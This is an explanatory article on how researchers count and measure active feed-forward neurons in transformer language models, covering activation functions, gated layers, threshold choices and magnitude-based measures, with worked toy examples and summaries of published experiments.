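# Measuring feed-forward neuron activity in transformers and what activation statistics show

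## Feed-forward neurons and why researchers count the active ones

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Most of a transformer's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are in its feed-forward layers. Each of these layers contains thousands of small units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number for every piece of text the model processes. Researchers use these numbers to count how many neurons are active on a text, or to average how strongly they activate, and often treat the result as a sign of how much of the network, or of its stored knowledge, is in use. The measurement takes little compute, since one pass of the text through the model is enough. Interpreting the result is harder, partly because "active" means something different in different kinds of layer, and partly because a neuron can be active for reasons that have little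 to do with recalling a fact.

### Tokens, blocks and the running vector

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length *d*. In the original transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, *d* was 512. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. (Many papers call a block a layer, so "layer 10" usually means the tenth block or the feed-forward layer inside it.)

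Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at the end of a question contains information about the words before it. The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position but different weights in each block.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so a running vector builds up from block to block at every position. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward step like this, with *r* for the running vector:

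x = LayerNorm(r)

y = FF(x)

new r = r + y

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to keep them in a standard range. After the last block, the model converts the running vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A feed-forward layer can therefore affect an answer only through what it adds to the running vector, either directly or by changing the input to later blocks.

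### The layer as a sum over neurons

The plain feed-forward layer is an activation function *f* between two matrices. Leaving out the small constant terms (biases) that some models add, Geva and colleagues' formula is:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The first matrix widens the vector, *f* acts on each entry separately, and the second matrix returns the result to length *d*. The widened vector had 2,048 entries in the original transformer and 4,096 in each block of the 16-block model that Geva and colleagues studied, for a total of 65,536 neurons in that model.

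Multiplying by a matrix is the same as taking a weighted sum of its rows, so the formula also reads as a sum over neurons:

zᵢ = x · kᵢ

aᵢ = f(zᵢ)

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Neuron *i* has input weights kᵢ (a row of K) and an output vector vᵢ (a row of V). Its **pre-activation**, zᵢ, is the value it computes from the input, including any bias, before applying the activation function. Its activation value is aᵢ. The output vector is fixed after training, but aᵢ changes with the text.

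A toy layer with *d* = 2 and four neurons shows the arithmetic. Let the input be x = (1, 2) and let *f* be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Neuron | Input weights | Pre-activation | Activation value | Output vector | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 3 | 3 | (0, −1) | (0, −3) |
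| 4 | (−2, 0.5) | −1 | 0 | (−3, 1) | (0, 0) |

The layer's output is (2, −3). Two of its four neurons are active, so the activation ratio is one half. Deleting neurons 2 and 4 would not change the output for this input, however large their output vectors are.

### What ReLU, GELU and SiLU do to a number

The original transformer used ReLU. Later models mostly use one of two smoother functions, GELU or SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. GELU multiplies *z* by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number is at most *z*. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed SiLU for game-playing networks in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. SiLU, which papers on language models often call Swish, multiplies *z* by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

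| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

ReLU, GELU and SiLU nearly agree on large positive inputs. On negative inputs, ReLU gives exactly zero, while GELU and SiLU give small negative numbers. As the input falls below zero, both GELU and SiLU dip to a minimum and then rise back towards zero. SiLU reaches its minimum, about −0.28, at a pre-activation of about −1.28. A neuron with a pre-activation of −1 therefore has a larger activation, in absolute value, than one with a pre-activation of −3.

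With SiLU in place of ReLU, the toy layer's output becomes roughly (1.08, −4.32). Deleting neurons 2 and 4 now changes the output, to (1.46, −2.86). The difference is this large only because neuron 2 has a long output vector, which can also happen in a trained model.

### Gated layers

Most current models have changed the layer itself too. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and its activation function with two matrices whose results multiply each other. In the notation now common:

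FF(x) = W_down · ( f(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The three matrices are the **gate projection**, the **up projection** and the **down projection**. The design is called SwiGLU when *f* is SiLU and GEGLU when *f* is GELU. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), while Google's Gemma models use a GELU gate.

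A neuron in a gated layer has two sets of input weights, so a researcher could record several different numbers for it. If its gate pre-activation is 3 and its up value is −0.5, SiLU gives a gate value of 2.858, and the product of the gate and up values is −1.43. This product multiplies the neuron's output vector, so the neuron's contribution is negative even though its gate value is clearly positive. If the up value were 0.01, the gate value would be the same, but the neuron would add almost nothing. A paper that reports "activations" for a gated layer therefore has to specify whether they are gate values or products.

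The matrices are easy to confuse because their names vary from paper to paper. In *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models*, Mu, Feng and colleagues (2024) write W_up for the matrix inside the activation function, which most others call the gate projection, and describe the other matrix as the gate.

A gated layer has three matrices where a plain one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. At the same activation ratio, the gated layer has fewer active neurons. Shazeer favored the gated designs because they predicted text better in tests. He attributed their success to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation.

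### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In a typical transformer, the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the blocks, with 8*d*² per block compared with 4*d*² for attention. But research on how these models work had focused on attention, and Geva and colleagues set out to explain what the feed-forward layers do.

Geva and colleagues started from the resemblance between a feed-forward layer and a key-value memory. Each entry in a key-value memory has a key, which is a vector to compare with the query, and a value, which is a vector to return. The memory compares the query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights and returns the weighted sum of the values. The feed-forward formula has the same structure, with the input as the query, the rows of K as keys and the rows of V as values. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) had already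 pointed out that a feed-forward layer looks like attention over a fixed set of keys and values. Geva and colleagues further conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text, and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

A standard neural memory applies a softmax, which makes every weight positive and forces the weights to sum to one, so counting the positive weights would always give the total number of entries. A feed-forward layer with ReLU has no such constraint. Many entries can be active on one token and few on the next, so the number of active entries is worth recording.

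To check the first half of the conjecture, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys, ten from each block, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for repeated patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every key. One key responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", another to time ranges, and another to television programmes. Keys in the lower blocks mostly matched surface features such as a shared last word, while those in the upper blocks more often matched topics.

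The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues treated each value vector as the model's final running vector and took its top-ranked token. In the upper blocks, that token matched the word that followed the fragment that most strongly activated the key for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. The match rate was close to zero in the lower ten blocks, possibly because vectors there do not yet use the same coding as the output.

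The neurons described above store learned patterns, such as a response to "substitutes", rather than facts one could look up in an encyclopedia. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended the key-value reading to facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They proposed that particular neurons express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. For each fact, they searched BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, for the neurons that most influenced the probability of the right answer, and they adjusted their cut-offs so that between two and five neurons remained on average. These "knowledge neurons" tended to be more active on prompts that expressed the fact. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) later used the activity of such neurons as an indicator that a model was recalling a fact during a reasoning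 task.

If neurons are memory entries that become active when the model expresses the corresponding fact, then many active neurons in a layer would suggest that it is retrieving a lot. But Dai and colleagues studied only a handful of neurons, chosen because they influenced one answer, while a count over the whole layer includes every neuron, whatever pattern it responds to. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also still introduces knowledge retrieval as only "one interpretation" of the layer.

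### Two sources for the same answer

These studies usually concern **parametric knowledge**, which is information a model can supply from its weights. **Contextual knowledge** is information the model reads from the prompt, such as from a document that a search system placed there.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, use the example of asking a model whom the US fought in World War 1. The model may answer "Germany" because it learned this in training or because it was given a passage reporting the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The answer alone does not reveal which source it used. Longpre and colleagues therefore edited the passage to name Taiwan instead, so that answering "Taiwan" indicates the model used the passage, while "Germany" indicates it used its weights. *DisentQA* (2022) addresses the same problem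 by training a single model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from its weights.

Most questions people ask a model don't come with an edited passage, so it would be useful to have an internal signal that distinguishes answers copied from the text from answers recalled from the model's weights. Feed-forward activity is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't separate the two cases cleanly. A model that copies "Taiwan" from the passage still needs its weights to parse the sentence and match it to the question, and its feed-forward neurons are active while it does so.

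### From saving computation to interpreting models

Researchers began counting active neurons largely to save computation. When an activation value is exactly zero, the computer can skip that neuron's weights and still get the same output, as with neurons 2 and 4 in the toy layer under ReLU. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, counted neurons with positive ReLU outputs for this reason. They wanted to group neurons that are active together and run only the groups needed for a given input. They also set out to study how a model uses the knowledge in its feed-forward layers.

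In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) explicitly defined a neuron as activated if its value after ReLU is strictly positive. They mainly studied T5, a text model that already used ReLU, and a vision transformer that used GELU. They retrained the vision transformer with ReLU to make activated neurons easier to count, and its accuracy fell very slightly.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that these models mostly combine gated layers with SiLU or GELU and do not produce exact zeros. Researchers who study already trained models can therefore seldom use exact zeros to identify inactive neurons. Mu and colleagues still counted active neurons, treating a neuron as active when the activation function's output is above zero. They wanted to explain why a model translates better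 when the prompt contains the same sentence in several languages, not to make the model faster. They reasoned that knowledge is stored in different neurons, so more languages might activate more of them.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, used the same rule to study whether a model relies on its weights or on the passage it is given. They define a layer's activation ratio on a token as the fraction of its neurons with a positive activation value, and they interpret a higher ratio as greater involvement of parametric knowledge. In the work on saving computation, anyone could check that removing a neuron with zero activation left the output unchanged. Huang and colleagues' interpretation also assumes that neurons with negative activations contribute little and that those with positive activations supply the kind of knowledge the question asks for.

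## Choosing the value to record and when a neuron counts as active

To count active neurons, a researcher has to decide which value to record from each neuron and how large it must be for the neuron to count as active. These decisions matter little in a ReLU layer, where every activation value is either zero or positive, but they can greatly change the count in the gated SiLU layers of most current models. Different papers have made different choices.

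A gated neuron has four values that can be recorded. *Prox* (2026), which describes a way to skip computation in SwiGLU layers, gives separate symbols to three of them: the up value, the gate value after SiLU, and the product of the two. The fourth is the gate pre-activation. Mu and colleagues use the gate value to count active neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the word "neurons" only for the products.

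### The activation ratio

The **activation ratio** describes one token in one layer. For a layer with N neurons, it is

R = (number of neurons with zᵢ > 0) / N

where zᵢ is the pre-activation of neuron *i*, or its gate pre-activation if the layer is gated. If 3,000 of a layer's 12,000 neurons have a positive pre-activation on some token, the ratio is 0.25. A neuron at 0.001 counts for as much as a neuron at 10.

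Many papers apply the test to the activation value instead, and count the neurons with f(zᵢ) > 0. For the three common activation functions this gives the same count, because each function multiplies its input by a factor that is never negative:

ReLU(z) = z · (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

Both Φ(z) and sigmoid(z) lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the output of GELU and SiLU always has the same sign as the input. ReLU's output is positive exactly when its input is, so for all three functions a positive output means a positive pre-activation.

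The two counts agree only when the cut-off is zero. To output more than 1, a neuron needs a pre-activation above 1 under ReLU, above about 1.14 under GELU and above about 1.28 under SiLU. Even with a cut-off of zero, the counts disagree for the product in a gated layer, because a negative up value reverses the sign.

### Extending the ReLU rule to smooth and gated layers

In ReLU models the rule is clearly justified because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output. Mu and colleagues wanted to apply the same count to models such as Bloom, which uses GELU, and Qwen, which uses SwiGLU. These functions don't normally produce exact zeros, so the researchers needed a further argument.

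According to Mu and colleagues, GELU and SiLU shrink any negative input to a value "close to or equal to zero", so a neuron with a negative input is inhibited much as it would be under ReLU.

For gated layers they regroup the formula. With gᵢ for the gate pre-activation, uᵢ for the up value and vᵢ for the output vector, a neuron adds

f(gᵢ) · uᵢ · vᵢ = f(gᵢ) · (uᵢvᵢ)

to the layer's output. If uᵢvᵢ is treated as a single vector, the gated neuron looks like a plain one with activation value f(gᵢ), and the old count applies without change.

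The first step holds only for strongly negative inputs. The share of a negative input's size that survives is sigmoid(z) for SiLU and Φ(z) for GELU:

| Pre-activation | Share left by SiLU | Share left by GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 48% | 46% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 31% |
| −1 | 27% | 16% |
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −4 | 2% | 0.003% |

Treating a neuron with a negative pre-activation as inactive is sound at −4, especially for GELU. But at −0.1 SiLU outputs 48% of its input, compared with 52% at +0.1, so the cut-off at zero falls where the neurons on either side are most alike. The cut-off can also count one neuron as active and exclude another whose gate value is larger in absolute terms. SiLU's most negative output, about −0.28 at a pre-activation of −1.28, is larger in size than its output for any pre-activation between 0 and 0.45. Yet a neuron at 0.3 counts as active and one at −1.28 does not.

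The regrouping is correct algebra, but one could also group the terms as uᵢ · (f(gᵢ)vᵢ) and treat the up value as the activation. The gate differs in that its function flattens on one side, so the argument depends on how flat that side is. If f(gᵢ) is exactly zero, the neuron adds nothing whatever its up value is, but if f(gᵢ) is only small, a large up value can still make the product large.

### Four gated neurons, counted four ways

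A small invented layer shows how far the choices can pull apart. It has four SiLU-gated neurons:

| Neuron | Gate pre-activation | Gate value | Up value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.76 | −1.0 | −1.76 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.19 | 6.0 | −1.13 |
| 4 | −4.0 | −0.07 | 3.0 | −0.22 |

Here are four rules a researcher might apply to it:

| Rule | Active neurons | Activation ratio |
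|---|---|---|
| Gate value above 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Absolute gate value above 0.1 | 1 and 3 | 0.50 |
| Product above 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Absolute product above 0.1 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.75 |

The same layer on the same token has a ratio of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, depending on the rule. The first two rules give the same ratio but count different neurons as active.

The absolute values of the products add up to about 3.12. Neurons 3 and 4, which the usual gate rule treats as inactive, supply about 43% of that total. Neuron 2, which the gate rule treats as active, supplies about 0.3%. Neuron 2 is also the only neuron that counts as active when the sign of the product is used instead.

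The up value of 6.0 is illustrative, and the example doesn't show how often a trained model combines a slightly negative gate with a large up value. The total also ignores the lengths of the output vectors, which affect how much each neuron adds to the output.

### Why the product's sign is a poor test

A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that it can do either strongly, because when the gate pre-activation is clearly positive, a large up value of either sign gives a large product. Counting a neuron as active only when the product is positive would miss the cases where it subtracts.

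Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its output vector leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Reversing neuron 1 above in this way changes its product from −1.76 to +1.76, which raises the number of positive products from one to two. Reversing neurons 3 and 4 as well would raise it to four out of four. So the share of positive products in a layer depends partly on an arbitrary choice of signs for each neuron, which is unrelated to the text.

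Reversing the sign of the gate weights would change what the neuron computes, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. This is a good reason to use the gate if one counts by sign at all. Trained models also provide some support for this choice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that a neuron's largest products fall into two groups, one with strongly positive up values and one with strongly negative ones. The gate pre-activation is positive in both groups, so counting positive gates includes a neuron's strongest responses of either sign.

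The weaker responses are harder to dismiss. Gerstner and Schütze report neurons for which it is clearly wrong to treat SiLU and GELU as "essentially ReLU", which they observe people often do. In one example, a neuron's gate responds when a verb is likely to come next, and its up weights and output vector both point in the direction for the word "review". When the gate is positive, the neuron pushes the running vector further towards "review" if it already leans that way, and further away if it leans away. When the gate is slightly negative, SiLU returns a small negative number, so the neuron pushes against the existing lean. A count based on positive gates would record the neuron as inactive in this second case.

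Their classification of neurons, which covers 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, uses only the weights. It shows what a neuron would do with a slightly negative gate, but not how often real text produces one or whether the result affects the model's predictions. Testing for that effect requires removing the negative values and checking how the predictions change.

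### What negative pre-activations do in trained models

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They focused on a small group of unusual neurons, which they call Wasserstein neurons, in the matrix just before the activation function.

To find Wasserstein neurons, they ran text from Wikipedia articles through the model and collected every pre-activation of each neuron. They rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distribution and a standard bell curve. This distance is the least total movement needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Most neurons are fairly close to the bell curve. The Wasserstein neurons are the furthest from it, and the main experiments used the top 1% in each layer.

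Neurons with an odd distribution give very different pre-activations to very similar inputs. Kong and colleagues also measured this behaviour directly, by comparing the distance between pairs of outputs with the distance between the corresponding inputs. In the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons ranked highest by this measure overlapped strongly with those ranked highest by the oddness of their distribution, and repeating the main experiment with the direct measure led to the same conclusion.

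The intervention was simple. For each chosen neuron, Kong and colleagues replaced any negative pre-activation with zero and left the positive ones alone:

z′ = max(z, 0)

In a gated layer, this makes the gate value zero, so the product is also zero. The counting rule is based on the assumption that a negative pre-activation can be treated as zero in any neuron, and this change applies that assumption to the chosen neurons.

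Clamping 2% of neurons in this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled that of Qwen3 8B. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) The researchers also ran two controls. In the first, they clamped the same number of neurons chosen at random, in ten separate trials. In the second, they clamped neurons starting with those closest to the bell curve, and added more until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This took about 40% of the neurons in each layer of Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen3. Because perplexity rose equally in the second control and with the Wasserstein neurons, any remaining difference between the two is in which abilities the model lost.

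Kong and colleagues tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model scores a point when it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. They also ran eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and similar skills. The last column below is the plain average of their scores.

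| Model and condition | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| 1% Wasserstein neurons clamped | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| Perplexity-matched control | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
| 1% random neurons clamped | 81.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| 1% Wasserstein neurons clamped | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity-matched control | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
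| 1% random neurons clamped | 83.2 | 84.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, unchanged | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| 1% Wasserstein neurons clamped | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| Perplexity-matched control | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| 1% random neurons clamped | 82.4 | 84.7 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping 1% of Wasserstein neurons brought TSE scores close to chance and lowered scores on the other tests slightly or moderately. Clamping 40% or 50% of the ordinary neurons left grammar scores roughly unchanged, but lowered the average on the other tests by about eight points in Mistral and between ten and eleven in Llama. The contrast was weaker in Qwen3, where grammar scores fell more under the Wasserstein clamp than under the matched control, but the average on the other tests also fell very slightly more.

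As expected, the Wasserstein clamp in Llama made determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles harder to predict compared with the matched control, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The early layers were the most sensitive.

A single neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an older GELU model, shows how negative values can carry this kind of information. Kong and colleagues looked for the pairs of tokens with similar inputs that the neuron separated most, and found mostly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, one much more so than the other. GELU maps the very negative value to almost zero but keeps part of the milder one, so later layers can still tell the two tokens apart. Under the usual rule, the neuron counts as inactive on both tokens. In Llama, such pairs were less common, and more pairs had one positive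 and one negative value.

To check whether clamping does harm only by changing the overall size of the numbers that later layers receive, Kong and colleagues kept the size of each negative gate value but flipped its sign. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. The direction of the negative contribution therefore matters, and reversing the contribution is far worse than removing it.

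The negative side is still less important than the positive side. Setting the positive pre-activations of the same neurons to zero did more damage than clamping the negative ones. Clamping a random 1% of neurons had almost no effect, as one would expect from the counting rule.

An activation ratio covers the whole layer, so it applies the approximation to many neurons at once, and the matched control shows the effect of doing so. In Llama, removing the negative values of 40% of the most ordinary neurons lowered the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, from 81.1% to 60.4%. Each of those neurons contributes little when its pre-activation is negative, but together they contribute a good deal, including on questions that call for stored facts. This result is a bigger problem than the one about grammar for interpreting the number of positive gates as the amount of knowledge in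 use.

### Zero, fixed and percentile thresholds

Most studies of activation ratios, including the one by Mu and colleagues, set the cut-off at zero. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also do this in *Soft Reasoning*, where they add noise to the first token of a model's answer to get more varied solutions to a problem. To test whether the noise activated more neurons, they counted a neuron in a Llama model as active when its gate value exceeded zero.

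A threshold of zero needs no tuning and doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU layer, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output vector doesn't change the layer's output. The activation doubles, but its sign stays the same. However, if many pre-activations are close to zero, say between −0.1 and 0.1, a small shift in the input can move many of them across the threshold with hardly any effect on the output. This matters when the reported differences are small, like the few tenths of a percentage point that Mu and colleagues found between some of their prompts.

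A fixed threshold above zero excludes neurons that are barely active. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, use such a threshold to guess whether a model saw a given text in training. They record values after the activation function and count a neuron as active when its value is above 1.0. Then they find neurons that are active more often on known training texts than on other texts, and check whether a new text activates those neurons.

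Tang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 2 and found that the detector's accuracy changed little, except that it was lower near zero on one test set. This suggests that the detector, which depends on the contrast between two sets of texts, is not very sensitive to the threshold. It does not show that the activation ratio itself is equally stable. Raising the threshold can only lower the ratio, and may lower it more for one layer or model than for another.

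A fixed threshold is also sensitive to scale. Suppose neuron 3 in the example had up weights 20 times smaller and an output vector 20 times longer. Its contribution to the layer would be identical, but its product would be −0.057 instead of −1.13, and the magnitude would fall below a cut-off of 0.1. The same threshold can therefore be stricter in one layer than in another only because their weights reached different scales in training.

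Percentile thresholds adapt to the scale of the activations by keeping a fixed top percentage of neurons. In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) took the top 20% of activations in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had an extra round of training on human preferences, and compared how often each neuron was in the top group. These may not be feed-forward neurons, since they describe collecting activations from "each attention layer", but the same rule is easy to apply to a feed-forward layer.

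The rule is reasonable for that purpose, since it can show that different neurons rank highest in the two models, but it can't show that more neurons are active. If a researcher marks the top 20% of a layer's neurons as active on every token, the activation ratio is always 0.20, whatever the text and however the model processes it. The ratio would still be 0.20 if all the values shrank to a tenth of their size, so a finding that it "stayed constant" between two conditions would only restate the rule.

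Whether this happens depends on which values go into the ranking:

- If the ranking covers one layer on one token, the ratio of that layer is fixed in advance.
- If it pools all layers on one token, only the total is fixed. One layer can gain active neurons at the expense of another, so a rise in one layer's ratio may mean that values fell elsewhere.
- If the researcher finds the 80th percentile on a separate reference text and then keeps that number as the threshold, the ratio on new texts is free to move. It will be near 0.20 on text like the reference and may be higher or lower on other text.

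The third version comes closest to measuring how many neurons are active. Its result also depends on the reference text, so a ratio is not comparable with another if one threshold was set on encyclopedia articles and the other on program code.

### What a paper needs to state

Readers can interpret a ratio only if the paper specifies which value it recorded. In a gated layer, "activation" is ambiguous, and so is "the output of the up projection", because papers use "up projection" for different matrices. It is safest to state whether the value was recorded before the activation function, after it, or after multiplication by the other projection.

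The paper also has to state the full comparison, including whether it uses absolute values. In a layer whose four products were −1.76, 0.25, −1.13 and −0.05, "above 0.1" would select one neuron and "above 0.1 in absolute value" would select three.

If the threshold is not zero, readers need to know how the researchers chose it and whether the result holds at other thresholds. For a percentile threshold, they also need to know which neurons, layers and tokens were ranked, and whether the threshold could differ between texts.

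The last item is the number of neurons in the layer, since the same percentage means different numbers of active neurons in layers of different widths. A sufficient statement for one token, with an invented percentage, would be: "Of the 14,336 neurons in block 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, 24% had a gate pre-activation above zero at the last token of the prompt." Another researcher could repeat that count exactly. If a conclusion depends on small differences, it also helps to publish the distribution of pre-activations around zero, so that readers can see how many neurons a slightly different cut-off would add or remove.

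## Measuring how strongly neurons are active

An activation ratio ignores how strongly each neuron is active, so it can rise while the layer as a whole becomes less active. Measures of magnitude account for this strength. Researchers use several of them, and when two texts are compared, one measure can be higher for the first text while another is higher for the second.

### Mean size, concentration and output magnitude

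The simplest measure is the **mean absolute activation** of a layer with N neurons on one token:

M = (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_N|) / N

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative activations from cancelling. In a gated layer, it also removes the dependence on the arbitrary sign of the product. M rises when more neurons become active or when the same neurons become more strongly active, so a rise in M doesn't show which happened. A single very large value can also raise M.

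The **participation ratio** depends on how evenly the activity is spread:

P = (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_N|)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_N²)

If *k* neurons have activations of the same size and the rest are at zero, P equals *k*, so P can be read as an effective number of active neurons. Doubling every activation leaves P unchanged. Very small values hardly affect it, but one huge value can pull it down almost to 1. Even in a layer with no special sparsity, P is well below N. It is about 0.64N when activations follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

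*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies the same formula to the "energy" of each activation, normally its square, which gives large values even more weight. Its variable-width model had about 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers, more than a comparable constant-width model. The name "participation ratio" has another common meaning, so it matters what a paper puts into the formula. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) computes it from the covariance of the running vector over many tokens, which counts independent directions of variation. Ten neurons that always rise and fall together by the same amount would score 10 on each token with the formula above, but only 1 with the covariance version.

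A third option is the **smallest set of neurons that holds a share *p* of the total magnitude**. To find it, one sorts the neurons by absolute activation and adds them up from the largest until the sum reaches the chosen share. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Meaning Composition in the Human Brain with Composition Scores*, used a share of one half to decide which neurons to include in a comparison between LLaMA2-7B and brain scans. On ordinary web text, about 1,744 neurons per layer held more than half of the total, or 16% of the layer's 11,008. With bell-curve values the figure would be about 24%, so the activity was concentrated, but not dramatically so. (Gao and colleagues define activations with the formula for a plain layer, which leaves open whether they recorded gate values or products in this gated model.)

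None of these measures takes account of the output vector. A neuron's **output magnitude** does:

mᵢ = |aᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖

where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the output vector, and aᵢ has to be the product if the layer is gated. Output magnitude is the size of what the neuron adds to the running vector. Unlike the mean absolute activation, it doesn't depend on how a neuron's scale is split between its up weights and its output vector. It ignores direction, however. Two neurons can have large output magnitudes and cancel each other, and a large addition to the running vector need not favour any particular answer token.

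### Ten neurons in two states

Suppose a layer has ten neurons. In case A, five have an activation of 0.2 and the rest are at zero. In case B, two have an activation of 2.0 and the rest are at zero.

| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Participation ratio | 5 | 2 |
| Smallest set holding half the total | 3 | 1 |

From A to B, the activation ratio falls by more than half while the mean magnitude becomes four times as large. The layer would therefore seem less active if only the ratio were reported, and more active if only the mean were. When inactive neurons are exactly zero, the mean is the ratio multiplied by the average magnitude of the active neurons: 0.5 × 0.2 in case A and 0.2 × 2.0 in case B. Reporting these two factors separately would show that fewer neurons are active in B, but that their average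 magnitude is ten times as large.

Output magnitude can again change which case ranks as stronger. If the neurons active in case A have output vectors of length 10 and those active in case B have output vectors of length 1, the average output magnitude is 1.0 in case A and 0.4 in case B. Case A is then stronger by this measure, even though its activations are ten times smaller.

If the five idle neurons in case A move from zero to 0.01, the activation ratio doubles to 1.0, but the mean rises only to 0.105 and the participation ratio only to 5.5. A smooth activation function produces many such small values, so the participation ratio is often a better guide to how many neurons matter than a count of values above zero. It doesn't show whether those neurons are strongly active, so it needs to be paired with a measure of size.

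### Choosing a threshold by the error it causes

Magnitude can also supply a threshold for counting. Instead of picking a number such as zero or 1.0, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, asked how much a layer's output would change if the neurons below the threshold were missing. They call this change the cumulative errors of tail truncation, or CETT. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each token and layer, compute the vector that each neuron adds to the output, nᵢ = aᵢvᵢ, and its length, which is the output magnitude.
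2. Pick a candidate threshold ε and collect all the neurons whose output magnitude is below it.
3. Add up the vectors of those neurons, and divide the length of the sum by the length of the layer's full output. The result is the CETT.
4. If the CETT is within the error one is willing to accept, try a higher threshold. If not, try a lower one.
5. Keep the highest acceptable threshold, and count the neurons that reach it as active.

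To limit the number of candidates, Zhang and colleagues usually take 1,000 quantiles of the observed magnitudes and run a binary search over them.

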